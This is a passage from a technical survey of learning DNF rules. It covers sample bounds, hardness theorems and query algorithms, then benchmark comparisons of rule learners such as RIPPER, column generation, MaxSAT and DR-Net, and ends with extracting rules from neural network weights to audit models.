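The bound also has to cover data in which nothing generalises, though real data is rarely like this. Suppose the only inputs that occur are the 1,140 with exactly three predicates true. A 3-DNF can label these in any way, by including or omitting one term for each, so seeing one input's label reveals nothing about the others. If the labels were chosen by coin flips, a learner would have to see 90% of these inputs to reduce its expected error to 5%, which takes about 2,600 random draws.

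None of this guarantees a readable result. If the hidden rule is a single term of two literals, elimination with k = 3 keeps that term, the 36 three-literal terms that extend it, and any wrong term that no example has yet refuted. The 36 extensions are easy to remove, but removing a wrong term requires a counterexample.

### When the output has to be short

Readers usually care more about the number of terms than about their length, so k-term DNFs are the more natural target. Learning them takes little data but can take too much computation. There are at most 3^60 three-term DNFs over 20 predicates, so about 1,380 examples are enough. A learner is *proper* if its output has the same form as the hidden rule. Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn three-term DNFs unless every problem in the class NP has a fast randomised algorithm, which almost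 nobody expects.

The proof, which Servedio retells, uses a problem that is among the hardest in NP: deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with three colours so that linked points always differ. Each point has its own predicate and a "yes" example in which only that predicate is false. Each link has a "no" example in which only the predicates of its two ends are false.

If a colouring exists, a three-term DNF fits all these examples. The term for red requires the predicate of every point that is not red, and the other two terms follow the same pattern. A red point's "yes" example makes the red term true. A link's "no" example makes all three terms false, because the link's two ends have different colours and so each term requires the predicate of at least one end.

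Conversely, any three-term DNF that fits the examples gives a colouring, in which each point takes its colour from a term that is true on its "yes" example. If two linked points shared a term, the term couldn't mention either point's predicate, so it would also be true on the link's "no" example. A fast proper learner would therefore solve the colouring problem if it were run on random draws from these examples, with ε too small to allow any mistake, and the three terms it returned were checked for fit.

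Learning a two-term DNF is NP-hard even if the output may have any fixed number of terms and only has to beat guessing, according to earlier proofs described in *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (Ghoshal and Saket, 2019). The paper extends this result to outputs that combine any fixed number of linear threshold functions. In its hard cases, a two-term DNF fits every example and a single AND fits almost all of them, but finding a rule of the permitted form that does noticeably better than guessing is NP-hard.

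The problem becomes easy once the output may be a k-CNF. Multiplying out a two-term DNF such as (a AND b) OR (c AND d) gives

(a OR c) AND (a OR d) AND (b OR c) AND (b OR d),

and in the same way any k-term DNF becomes a CNF with at most k literals per clause. A mirror image of elimination learns it by starting with every such clause and deleting those that are false on a "yes" example. For three terms and 20 predicates, there are again 9,921 candidates and the bound is again 137,600 examples, a hundred times the number that would identify a good three-term DNF if anyone could search for it efficiently.

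Learning a CNF in place of a three-term DNF works well for a program that only has to predict. But someone who wanted three readable terms may get thousands of clauses, all of which must be true for a yes, and the learned CNF need not be equivalent to any three-term DNF. A no is easier to explain, because one false clause of at most three literals is a complete reason for it.

### DNFs with many long terms

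Valiant also asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could learn DNFs with no fixed limit on the number or length of their terms. The fastest known algorithm, by Adam Klivans and Servedio, takes time 2^(about n^(1/3)) when the number of terms is polynomial in n. They proved that any DNF with s terms is equivalent to a threshold on a weighted sum of products, each containing at most about n^(1/3) × log s predicates. The algorithm uses linear programming to find weights that fit the examples. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in the 1960s that some DNFs need products of about n^(1/3) predicates, so a much faster algorithm would need a different idea. The algorithm outputs a long weighted sum rather than DNF terms that a person could read.

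Nobody can currently prove that learning DNFs in polynomial time is impossible, because such a proof would also show that P differs from NP. Amit Daniely and several co-authors have instead derived hardness from other unproven assumptions. Their proofs use the fact that a DNF learner could tell whether examples were labelled by a hidden DNF or by coin flips, since it can predict new labels successfully only in the first case. If no fast algorithm can tell the two kinds of data apart, then no fast algorithm can learn DNFs, whatever form its output takes.

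In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2014) assumed that a very broad family of random constraint problems is hard. Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted that assumption in 2015, so this first proof no longer supports its conclusion.

By then Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Complexity theoretic limitations on learning DNF's*, had already replaced it with a narrower assumption about K-SAT formulas, which are CNFs with K literals in each clause. A random formula with enough clauses is almost certainly impossible to satisfy, but certifying this is difficult, and known algorithms need about n^(K/2) clauses to do it. The paper assumes that no fixed power of n is enough for every K. This implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNFs whose number of terms grows faster than log n, even with an error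 only slightly below one half.

In *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, Daniely and Vardi (2021) lowered the threshold for hardness further, to any number of terms that grows with n, however slowly. Since Valiant's method handles any constant number, this leaves almost no gap between the cases known to be learnable and those shown to be hard. They assume that some function stretches a short random string into a much longer one that looks random to every polynomial-time algorithm, even though each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits. Their main evidence for this assumption is that the leading candidate functions resist known kinds of attack.

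In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI verified the result with the proof checker Lean. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not make P equal to NP. The disproof doesn't contradict the assumptions about K-SAT and pseudorandom strings, which rule out only polynomial-time algorithms, and it doesn't affect Pitt and Valiant's result. It does remove the support for one result in Servedio's survey, a lower bound of roughly n^(log log s) on the time needed to learn s-term DNFs with a DNF as output. The proof of that bound assumed a stronger version of the hypothesis that also covers randomised algorithms, and this version fails whenever the original does.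 The bound might still be true, but it would need a different proof.

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. In *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning*, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020) proved that a noisy version of it needs at least 2^Ω(n^(1/3)) steps to learn DNFs in the worst case. For suitable families of DNFs and input distributions, any fixed function has almost no correlation with the average member of the family, so the gradient contains little information about which DNF produced the labels. This bound needs no unproven assumption and nearly matches Klivans and Servedio's running time, but it covers a narrower class of algorithms. Daniely and Vardi note that a common framework for such bounds excludes stochastic gradient descent, which uses training examples individually.

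### Choosing the questions

So far the learner has had to use whatever examples arrive. Someone auditing a trained model can instead choose an input and see what the model returns, which learning theorists call a *membership query*. Neither a learner with a fixed dataset nor an auditor with only a log of past decisions can do this.

Queries are most obviously useful for monotone DNFs, which contain no negations. Dana Angluin adapted one of Valiant's algorithms for them. The algorithm starts with an input that the model classifies as positive and switches its true predicates to false one at a time, undoing any switch that makes the classification negative. The predicates still true at the end form a term of the rule. To find the next term, the algorithm draws random inputs until it finds one that the model classifies as positive but that satisfies none of the terms found so far. For a five-term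 rule over 20 predicates, with ε and δ at 0.05, it stops after 96 draws in a row without such an input, and it needs at most 100 queries and 576 random examples.

Without queries, monotone DNFs are essentially as hard to learn as DNFs in general, because a new predicate can replace each negated one, as "path clear" could replace NOT L. In random examples, exactly one of L and "path clear" is true, but Angluin's algorithm may need to query an input where both are true or both are false. An auditor faces the same problem whenever predicates depend on one another. For example, no real state of the grid has both lava ahead and a clear path.

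For DNFs with negations, Jeffrey Jackson's 1997 algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, the number of terms and 1/ε if all 2^n inputs are equally likely. It uses queries to find parity functions that correlate with the hidden rule, gives more weight to the inputs it still gets wrong, and repeats. The output is a vote among parities, each of which may need an enormous DNF to express.

Vitaly Feldman proved, under the same assumption as Pitt and Valiant's result, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn arbitrary DNFs under arbitrary input distributions if it must output a DNF, even if it can make queries. According to Ghoshal and Saket, this remains true if the output may have n^(γc) terms when the hidden rule has n^c, for any constant γ.

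Some newer algorithms also use *equivalence queries*, in which the learner proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if it is wrong. Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich showed in 1992 how to learn any k-term DNF exactly with both kinds of query, in time polynomial in n and 2^k. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) made the first improvement since then, replacing 2^k with 2^(about √k). This raises the number of terms that can be learned in polynomial time from about log n to about (log n)². The new algorithm uses membership queries to recover all but at most 2k literals of each term, then learns weights for combinations of these partial terms with a few other predicates, so the result is again a weighted vote.

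The same team's other algorithm, from *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025), does produce a DNF. It starts from a "yes" input and flips random predicates, using queries to stay among "yes" inputs. If several walks end at inputs that make the same term true, the literals those inputs share probably make up that term. When all s terms of the hidden rule have the same length, the output has on the order of s × log(1/ε) terms. The running time is quasi-polynomial, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. For DNFs in general, the method gives only a long list of candidate terms. At least one is very likely to be a real term, but that term might almost never be true in practice.

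### Two uses of the theory in 2026

In *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, Valiant (2026) proposes recoding text so that rules about relations between people or things become k-DNFs. One such rule is that z takes revenge on x if x insulted someone whom z likes. A language analyser would attach markers to the words. If Bob insulted Joe and Sue likes Joe, Bob gets the marker "insulter", Joe gets "insulted" and "liked", and Sue gets "liker". The condition for revenge is then an AND of four markers at three positions in the text. The whole rule is an OR of such terms over all possible positions, which makes it a 4-DNF.

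Valiant proves that this works for a broad class of relational rules as long as no relation occurs twice in the passage. If one does, as when Sue likes Bill and Joan likes Joe, the markers no longer show who likes whom, and the DNF wrongly predicts that Sue will take revenge for Joe. Valiant argues that the trained model need not learn this exact DNF, and that a system could detect passages with repeated relations and decline to make predictions on them.

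The DNF therefore serves as evidence that the rule is learnable, and nobody is expected to read it. That evidence is limited, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be impractical. Even without markers, a 1,000-word passage with a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 50 million predicates and more than 10^29 possible four-literal terms, far too many for literal elimination. Valiant hopes that real rules are much easier because related words tend to be close together. One relational rule needs a million terms if its two positions can each be anywhere in the passage, but only 400 if each is limited to 20 places. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes training easier.

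*Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (Joshi, Magen and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the pseudorandomness assumption. It studies learning from written reasoning steps as well as final answers. Steps written by a single reasoner can make an otherwise hard problem easy. The paper shows that the problem can become hard again with two reasoners who always reach the same answer by different steps, even if every example is labeled with its author. This happens when the questions are divided between the reasoners in a pattern that is itself hard to learn. A program can imitate each reasoner on the questions that reasoner answered, but it can't tell which one to imitate on a new question. An efficient algorithm exists if the program can choose which reasoner to ask during training.

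The theorem's hard examples are chains of linear threshold functions, so it doesn't apply directly to DNFs. It still suggests caution about pooling explanations from several annotators just because their verdicts agree.

### What this means for extracting rules from a model

An auditor can have a trained model label as many inputs as the available compute allows. A small network can produce 137,600 labels with very little compute, but that would be too many for a human annotator. With 20 predicates that can be set independently, an auditor could query all 1,048,576 combinations. The remaining task would be circuit minimisation, which is still difficult but involves no guessing about unseen cases.

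The hardness theorems concern the worst-case rules and input distributions as the number of predicates grows, so they don't show that any particular model is hard to summarise. They rule out a method that is always fast, always succeeds and always gives a short DNF. Practical rule learners give up at least one of these guarantees.

A more serious gap is that most of the positive results assume that some DNF of the right form matches the labels perfectly, which is unlikely when the labels come from a neural network. Elimination would discard a term that agrees with the network on 999 inputs out of 1,000 as soon as it met the exception. Michael Kearns showed how to adapt many PAC algorithms to labels that flip at random with any probability below one half, but a network's departures from a simple rule are usually systematic. Servedio notes that in that setting, even an efficient method for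 finding a nearly optimal single AND would give an efficient learner for all DNFs. Failing to find a short rule with high fidelity is therefore weak evidence that no such rule exists.

Checking a proposed rule is much easier than finding one. If a rule disagrees with the source model on more than 5% of inputs, the chance that the two agree on all of 59 fresh random inputs is below 5%. This is true for any number of predicates and any method of finding the rule, but the inputs must come from the population on which the rule is supposed to hold.

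## How rule learners perform on labelled data

Practical rule learners start from labelled examples, some with wrong labels, and look for a short DNF that matches most of the labels. Their results depend on what they optimise, how they search, and which predicates they can use.

### Greedy covering

AQ, the oldest approach, builds a rule set one term at a time, setting aside the positive examples that each term covers. CN2 keeps this loop but lets a term cover a few negative examples, so one mislabelled example cannot rule out a good term. RIPPER, which William Cohen published in 1995, grows each term on one part of the data and prunes it on the rest. It is fast, and *Bayes Point Rule Set Learning* (Aiolli, Bergamin and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers still consider it state of the art.

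These programs mostly choose the best next term given the terms they already have. They don't search for the rule set with the best overall balance of errors and length, and users can't set how many errors an extra literal must eliminate to justify the added length.

### Column generation

Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018), in *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, wrote the whole task as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. Every possible term has a variable, which is 1 if the term is in the rule set and 0 if not. The program minimises the *Hamming loss*:

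(positive examples that no chosen term covers) + (for each negative example, the number of chosen terms that cover it)

A budget C limits the complexity of the rule set, counted as one for each term plus one for each literal in it. Hamming loss can exceed the number of errors. A negative example that satisfies three terms adds 3 to the loss, because all three terms would have to be removed for the rule set to classify it as negative.

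The turning rule from the grid example, (L AND S) OR (NOT L AND G), has a complexity of 6 and makes no errors on the eight possible states. Any rule with a complexity of 5 or less makes at least one error. For example, S OR (NOT L AND G) wrongly turns left when the left square is safe but there is no lava ahead and no goal on the left.

With 20 predicates there are about 3.5 billion possible terms, too many to list. Column generation starts with a few terms and adds others only when they can help. It temporarily allows fractional variables, which turns the problem into a linear program that a computer can solve quickly. The solution also assigns prices. The price μ of a positive example is the loss that would disappear if nothing had to cover that example, and λ is the loss that one more unit of budget would save. For any term not yet on the list, the *reduced cost* is

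(negatives it covers) − (sum of μ over the positives it covers) + λ × (its complexity).

A term with a negative reduced cost can lower the loss. Finding the term with the lowest reduced cost is the *pricing problem*, a separate integer program that decides which literals to put in a single term. Here is how this works for the turning rule, with a budget of 6 and S as the only starting term:

1. S covers three of the four "yes" states and one "no" state, so the loss is 2. The uncovered "yes" state has a price of 1, and the other three share a price of 1, say a third each. Some budget is left over, so λ is 0. NOT L AND G covers the uncovered state, one of the other three and no "no" states. Its reduced cost is −4/3, the lowest of any term.
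2. With S and NOT L AND G, the loss is 1. The two "yes" states with lava ahead now carry a total price of 1, because only S covers them. L AND S covers both and no "no" states, so its reduced cost is −1.
3. With L AND S available, the program drops S and the loss falls to 0.

When no term has a negative reduced cost, the linear program is optimal over all terms, including those the computer never listed. The linear program's loss, rounded up, is then a lower bound on the loss of every rule set within the budget. A rule set that reaches this bound has the lowest possible Hamming loss on the training data. If the search stops early, a weaker bound is still available. Every term uses at least 2 units of the budget C, so a rule set can contain at most C/2 terms. If the linear program's current loss is 40, the budget is 20 and the lowest reduced cost is −0.5, no rule set within the budget can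 have a loss below 40 − 10 × 0.5 = 35.

Dash and colleagues could run this exact version only on data with up to about two thousand examples and a few hundred predicates. On larger data they limited the time for pricing, fell back on a heuristic search over terms of up to five literals, and sampled examples and predicates at random. A solver then chose the best subset of the terms generated so far. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) uses the same two stages and notes that a fully exact search would take too long in practice. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) adapts the method to a different task, using a heuristic search for terms and a greedy final selection without an integer-programming solver. A rule set described as the product of column generation is therefore not necessarily optimal.

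The main test used tenfold cross-validation on 15 public datasets, eight of which are shown in the table. Tenfold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. Complexity is the number of terms plus the total number of literals.

| Dataset | Column generation: accuracy | Complexity | RIPPER: accuracy | Complexity | Random forest: accuracy |
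|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% | 32.0 | 98.2% | 32.9 | 98.8% |
| Bank marketing | 90.0% | 9.9 | 89.9% | 56.4 | 88.7% |
| Adult (income) | 83.5% | 88.0 | 83.6% | 133.3 | 84.7% |
| Magic (telescope) | 85.3% | 93.0 | 84.5% | 177.3 | 86.6% |
| Heart | 78.9% | 11.3 | 79.3% | 16.0 | 82.5% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 74.1% | 4.5 | 73.4% | 17.0 | 76.1% |
| Gas sensors | 98.0% | 123.9 | 99.0% | 145.3 | 99.7% |
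| ILPD (liver) | 69.6% | 10.9 | 69.8% | 9.5 | 69.8% |

The eight winning lines in tic-tac-toe, the dataset on which nested k-DNFs lost so much accuracy, have a complexity of exactly 32. Column generation was never more than one point less accurate than RIPPER, and often used much shorter rules. But a complexity of 88 on Adult means about 18 terms if each has four literals. On ILPD, two other learners returned an empty rule set, which gives every patient the same answer, yet their 71.5% accuracy was higher than that of both the learned rules and the random forest.

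Results also depend on how the budget is chosen. On the heart data, the best budget gave 81.3% on the test folds, but choosing the budget from the training data alone gave the 78.9% in the table, which is the fairer estimate.

### MaxSAT

Malioutov and Meel gave the search to a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies the most valuable combination of logical constraints when it can't satisfy them all. Their system, MLIC, has a fixed number of clauses. The solver decides which predicates go into each clause and which examples to write off as noise, and the rule must classify all the other examples correctly. It minimises

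(number of literals) + λ × (number of errors).

With λ = 10, correcting one more example justifies up to ten extra literals. Malioutov and Meel proved that increasing λ never makes the optimal rule shorter and never increases its training errors.

To produce a DNF, MLIC learns a CNF for the "no" class and negates it. Ghosh and Meel (2020), in *IMLI*, give an example. Suppose the learned rule for "no" is

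(male OR under 50) AND (graduate OR income at least 1,500).

The rule for "yes" is then

(not male AND 50 or over) OR (not a graduate AND income below 1,500).

The two rules have the same number of literals and make the same errors, so the trick costs nothing.

MLIC's results varied widely. On a dataset about online discussion of computer hardware, it reached 96.9% accuracy with 4 literals, while RIPPER reached 96.8% with 57.5. On Adult, MLIC reached only 75.5% with 51.5 literals, slightly below the roughly 76% from answering "no" for everyone, while RIPPER reached 85.2% with 74.5. The solver ran out of time on five of the nine datasets, including Adult, and returned the best rule it had found, so the theorem about λ doesn't apply to those results.

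IMLI speeds this up by splitting the training data into parts and learning from one part at a time. Each literal added to or dropped from the previous part's rule incurs a small penalty. On the ionosphere data, training time fell from 917 seconds to half a second. Test accuracy across nine datasets fell by 1.1 points on average.

IMLI's rules were usually shorter too, but a low literal count did not always make them easy to understand. Its rule for high income in the Adult dataset has 28 literals, compared with 107.6 for RIPPER. All 28 are in a single term, and 27 of them are negated. Eleven exclude countries of origin, including Hungary, Jamaica and Laos. Ghosh and Meel describe their rules as intuitive, but that is hard to accept for this one.

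### Training a two-layer network

Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, searched by gradient descent instead. Each unit in the first layer of their network, DR-Net, represents a term, and a single output unit joins the chosen terms with OR. For inputs x that are 0 or 1, a term unit computes

(sum of w × x) − (sum of the positive weights) + 1.

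The unit adds up its weighted inputs, subtracts the sum of its positive weights and adds 1. The total equals 1 only if every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0. Otherwise it is smaller, and the unit outputs 0. For example, the term L AND NOT S, where L means lava is ahead and S means the left square is safe, could have weights of 0.8 on L and −0.5 on S. If lava is ahead and the left square is unsafe, the total is 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 1. If lava is ahead but the left square is safe, the total is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Inputs with zero weight don't appear in the term.

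The jump between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, so training mostly treats the value as if it had passed through unchanged. The objective is a classification loss plus a penalty on the expected number of terms and literals. Training alternates between the two layers, first learning terms and then selecting among them.

On Adult, DR-Net reached 83.0% with a complexity of 86, and column generation reached 82.7% with a complexity of 120. DR-Net's terms averaged 13.5 literals and column generation's averaged 3.8, so DR-Net used roughly six very long terms and column generation roughly 25 short ones, a difference that the total complexity does not show. A conventional deep network scored 84.3%.

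DR-Net's lead over column generation also depends on which implementation of column generation is used. Qiao and colleagues used a modified public implementation, which scored 83.7% on Magic, below DR-Net's 84.4%. Dash and colleagues had reported 85.3% for their own implementation. The two studies split and processed the data differently, so neither comparison establishes which method is better.

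### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, optimise all the terms together. They fix the maximum number of terms in advance, and a solver decides which literals each one contains. With n examples and m features, the objective is

(number of errors) + 0.06 × √(n/m) × (number of literals).

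With 900 examples and 100 features, the objective penalizes each literal as much as 0.18 errors. Unlike Hamming loss, it counts each wrong answer once. The baselines were a learner built on a logical satisfiability (SAT) solver, the rule learners LORD and RIPPER, and the decision-tree learner CART.

| Dataset | Integer program | SAT-based | LORD | RIPPER | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.0% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 94.3% | 93.4% |
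| Congressional votes | 96.6% | 91.0% | 95.4% | 94.9% | 95.6% |
| Car evaluation | 99.4% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.0% |
| Monk-2 | 100.0% | 98.7% | 87.2% | 73.5% | 97.8% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.2% | 97.9% | 93.2% |
| Mean of nine datasets | 99.0% | 97.5% | 96.8% | 94.3% | 97.3% |

The integer program was best or tied for best on all nine datasets. But the Monk problems and tic-tac-toe have exact logical answers, which favours a method that searches for exact rules. Pammer and colleagues report no rule lengths for these datasets, so we can't tell whether the rules are short enough to read.

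The Adult dataset, with more than 48,000 examples, was much harder. After 15 minutes the solver's accuracy was still 76.07%, the same as always predicting the lower income, and after two hours it had reached 80.3%. Starting from the rules found by RIPPER, a greedy method published in 1995, gave 84.8% after five minutes and 85.2% after two hours. Removing 70% of the connections that RIPPER had left unused raised accuracy to 85.5%. This was just over one point better than RIPPER alone, so most of the accuracy on this large dataset still came from RIPPER.

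Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, optimise coverage instead. They collect candidate rules from an ensemble of decision trees, keep those that are accurate and short enough, and look for a small set that covers as many examples as possible while limiting overlap. Coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a new rule adds less as the set grows, and greedy selection works well for such functions. Their GraphRules algorithm repeatedly takes the rule with the widest coverage and discards candidates that overlap it too much. The table gives means over 12 datasets.

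| | GraphRules | Interpretable Decision Sets | DefragTrees | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 82% | 76% | 80% |
| Coverage | 97% | 35% | 90% | 31% |
| Number of rules | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Literals in longest rule | 4 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

Each GraphRules rule assigns a class, so GraphRules' coverage includes cases that its rules classify as "no". A DNF for one class leaves those cases to the default. If 31% of cases are positive, a perfect DNF for the positive class covers exactly 31%, so low coverage alone is not a fault. Interpretable Decision Sets also has rules for every class, so its 35% coverage is a weakness. The default decided about two thirds of the cases, far more than the 14% to 22% that Lakkaraju and colleagues left to their fallbacks.

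The RIPPER baseline also calls for caution. Antony and colleagues limited it to ten rules, and it scored 66% on Magic. On the same dataset, Qiao and colleagues got 82.2% from RIPPER, and Dash and colleagues got 84.5%. The 18-point gap between versions of RIPPER is larger than most gaps between methods in these studies.

Bizzaro and Daniele (2025), in *Logic of Hypotheses*, train a network that selects parts of a formula and then converts into rules without changing its predictions. Across 12 datasets, the mean F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.85 for their rules, 0.89 for an ordinary neural network, and 0.84 for CRS, a rule set extracted from another kind of network. They then compared rule lengths on seven two-class datasets, five of which are in the table, forcing both methods to produce a DNF.

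| Dataset | CRS: terms | Literals per term | Logic of Hypotheses: terms | Literals per term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 118.8 | 6.1 | 14.3 | 4.8 |
| Magic | 73.7 | 2.7 | 30.6 | 2.8 |
| Adult | 10.8 | 2.4 | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 8.0 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Mushroom | 7.7 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 7.6 |

CRS produced shorter rule sets than Logic of Hypotheses on five of the seven datasets, but it sometimes produced enormous ones, which Logic of Hypotheses never did. Bizzaro and Daniele give no F1 scores for these DNF-only versions. The scores in their main comparison come from networks that could use layouts other than DNF, so they can't be matched with these rule-set lengths.

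### Cutting numbers into predicates

The studies also differ in how they turn numerical features such as age and income into predicates. Dash and colleagues compared each value with the feature's deciles, the nine values that divide the data into ten equal groups. Pammer and colleagues divided each feature's range into intervals and made a predicate for each one.

The choice between thresholds and intervals changes which rules are short. "Age is above the third decile" is one literal with decile thresholds, but with ten intervals and no negation it takes seven terms, one for each interval above the cut. Adding "and income is above the fifth decile" raises this to 7 × 5 = 35 terms. If negation is allowed, one term is enough, but it has eight literals, each ruling out an interval. Intervals give a shorter rule for a condition such as "age is in the fourth group", which takes one interval literal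 but two threshold literals.

Deciles are set without using the labels. Bizzaro and Daniele instead used a method that places cuts where they best separate the classes. The choice of method matters when the labels come from a source model. If the model's output changes at age 65 and the nearest deciles are 61 and 68, no rule built from deciles can contain the true cut-off. A reader could easily conclude that the output changes at 61 or 68.

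Categorical features raise a similar problem. Aiolli and colleagues compare two encodings for a feature with k values. In the first, a rule can only require one value or ignore the feature, which gives k + 1 options. In the second, each value has its own predicate, which rules can negate, and there are 2^k − 1 options. With 40 countries, the first gives 41 options and the second about a trillion. The second encoding lets a rule exclude a few countries at once, but it also allows IMLI's list of eleven unrelated countries.

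The way data is encoded can also distort a comparison. When Dash and colleagues ran the published code for Interpretable Decision Sets on the banknote data, it scored 65%, while the other rule-set learners scored about 99%. They suspected this was partly because the code was written for intervals, not thresholds.

### Many rule sets fit equally well

Dash and colleagues found that column generation scored 83.5% accuracy on Adult with a complexity of 88. RIPPER scored 83.6% with a complexity of 133, and another learner scored 83.0% with a complexity of 15. These rule sets are nearly equal in accuracy but would give a reader very different accounts of who earns a high income.

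Even the order of the examples can matter. FIND-RS, the basic algorithm of Aiolli and colleagues, takes positive examples one at a time. It widens an existing term to include each new example if it can do so without covering a negative. Otherwise it adds the example as a new full-length term. If it sees the turning rule's "yes" states in truth-table order, it returns (NOT L AND G) OR (L AND S). If it starts with the two states where the left square is safe and the goal is on the left, it returns

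(S AND G) OR (NOT L AND NOT S AND G) OR (L AND S AND NOT G).

The two rule sets give the same answer in all eight states. Real datasets lack most combinations, so different orders can also produce rule sets that disagree on new cases. Aiolli and colleagues used these disagreements by having rule sets from many orders vote, which made predictions significantly more accurate.

IMLI's rules can shift as new data arrives. Ghosh and Meel show a rule for identifying a species of iris, learned from four parts of the data in turn. The rule's upper limit on petal width went from 1.8 cm to 1.5 cm and back to 1.8 cm, and a condition on sepal width appeared only with the second part.

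The *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that score almost as well as the best one, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. It can grow quickly with the number of terms in a rule set. Suppose a rule set has five terms, and each has two alternatives that would change the answer on at most 0.1% of cases. Choosing among the three versions of each term gives 3^5 = 243 rule sets, all within half a percentage point of the original in accuracy.

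*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) shows that listing every near-optimal rule set is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Estimating the number of near-optimal rule sets and sampling them fairly are also hard in general. The problem is easier for short decision lists, and *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) aims to compute every near-optimal list up to a chosen length.

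More than one rule set can fit the same data well. Refitting on different samples shows which terms recur, though a recurring term may only reflect the learner's bias. When the labels come from a source model, an auditor can also query the model on inputs where two well-fitting rule sets disagree.

### Beyond tables

Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy, not fidelity, so a score of 83% on Adult doesn't show how closely a DNF could match a neural network trained on the same data. The network always gives the same answer to the same input, which should make it easier to match than noisy records of people's incomes. But its decision boundary may be too complicated for any short DNF to match closely.

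Table columns also have names and meanings, which pixels lack. Bizzaro and Daniele went a small step beyond tables by replacing each square of the tic-tac-toe boards with a picture of a handwritten digit. A network had to learn to tell the pictures apart and learn the rule for winning at the same time, using only labels for whether X had won. Their DNF version found the exact eight-term rule in 4 of 30 runs. A rival logic network's F1 score fell from 0.96 to 0.37 when it was converted into discrete rules. This test was still much easier than most image tasks, because the board was already divided into nine squares with three possible symbols, and a short exact rule was known to exist.

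Text raises the same difficulty. A rule might use the predicate "the review complains about the price", but a person or another model has to decide when that is true. If the rule misclassifies a review, the error could come from the rule or from that judgment.

Testing rules on separate rows doesn't show how well they match an agent over a sequence of decisions. If disagreements are independent, a rule set that matches the agent on 99% of single decisions will get through 100 steps without a disagreement only 37% of the time. If the rules control the agent, one wrong move can take it into states absent from the training data, where the 99% agreement rate no longer applies.

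## Networks built to be translated into DNF

Rules can match a network's outputs without reflecting how it computes them, so researchers have tried since the late 1980s to extract rules from its weights instead.

### Reading rules from ordinary weights

Units in simple networks are typically linear threshold functions, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If every input is 0 or 1, a program can find a unit's DNF by looking for the smallest sets of conditions that guarantee a total above the threshold. Take a unit with a threshold of 4.5 and weights of 4 on a, 3 on b, 2 on c and −2 on d. With a and b on, the total is at least 5 whatever c and d are, so a AND b is a term. With only a and c on, the total is 6, but d would reduce it to 4, so that term also needs NOT d. The same goes for b and c. The unit's exact DNF is

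(a AND b) OR (a AND c AND NOT d) OR (b AND c AND NOT d).

*Understanding the data*, an overview of rule extraction, calls this search the SUBSET algorithm and cites Towell and Shavlik's *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (1993). A unit with 20 inputs has more than a million subsets, so other early methods searched only some of them. In 1988 Saito and Nakano capped the number of conditions in a rule and used only conditions that occurred in the training set. Fu's KT algorithm used the weights to narrow the search and limited its depth. A limited search can miss terms, and the rules then fail to match some inputs that turn the unit on.

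Even a complete search can produce a DNF too long to read, as it does for a majority vote. Towell and Shavlik therefore extracted *M-of-N rules*, which are true when at least M of N listed conditions hold. Their method groups inputs with similar weights and gives each group a single shared weight, so the unit's output depends only on how many inputs in each group are on. If five weights lie between 1.9 and 2.1 and the threshold is 5, any three inputs turn the unit on, and the rule "at least 3 of these 5" replaces a DNF with ten terms.

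Their networks also had an advantage over most networks because many hidden units already had a meaning before training. A program had converted a set of rules written by people into each network's initial units and weights. Towell and Shavlik reported that the extracted rules closely matched the accuracy of the trained networks, which does not establish the rules' fidelity to those networks. *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell, Craven and Shavlik, 1991) also extracted rules for features that the network had constructed during training, an early form of *predicate invention*, which means learning the predicates themselves.

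*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) calls methods that use a network's parameters *decompositional* and methods that use its behaviour *pedagogical*. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) applies the behavioural approach to one neuron at a time. It fits a decision tree to each neuron in a network trained on the board game Othello, then turns the paths to "on" leaves into a DNF. If a path rules out both "E2 is theirs" and "E2 is empty", the program rewrites this as "E2 is mine".

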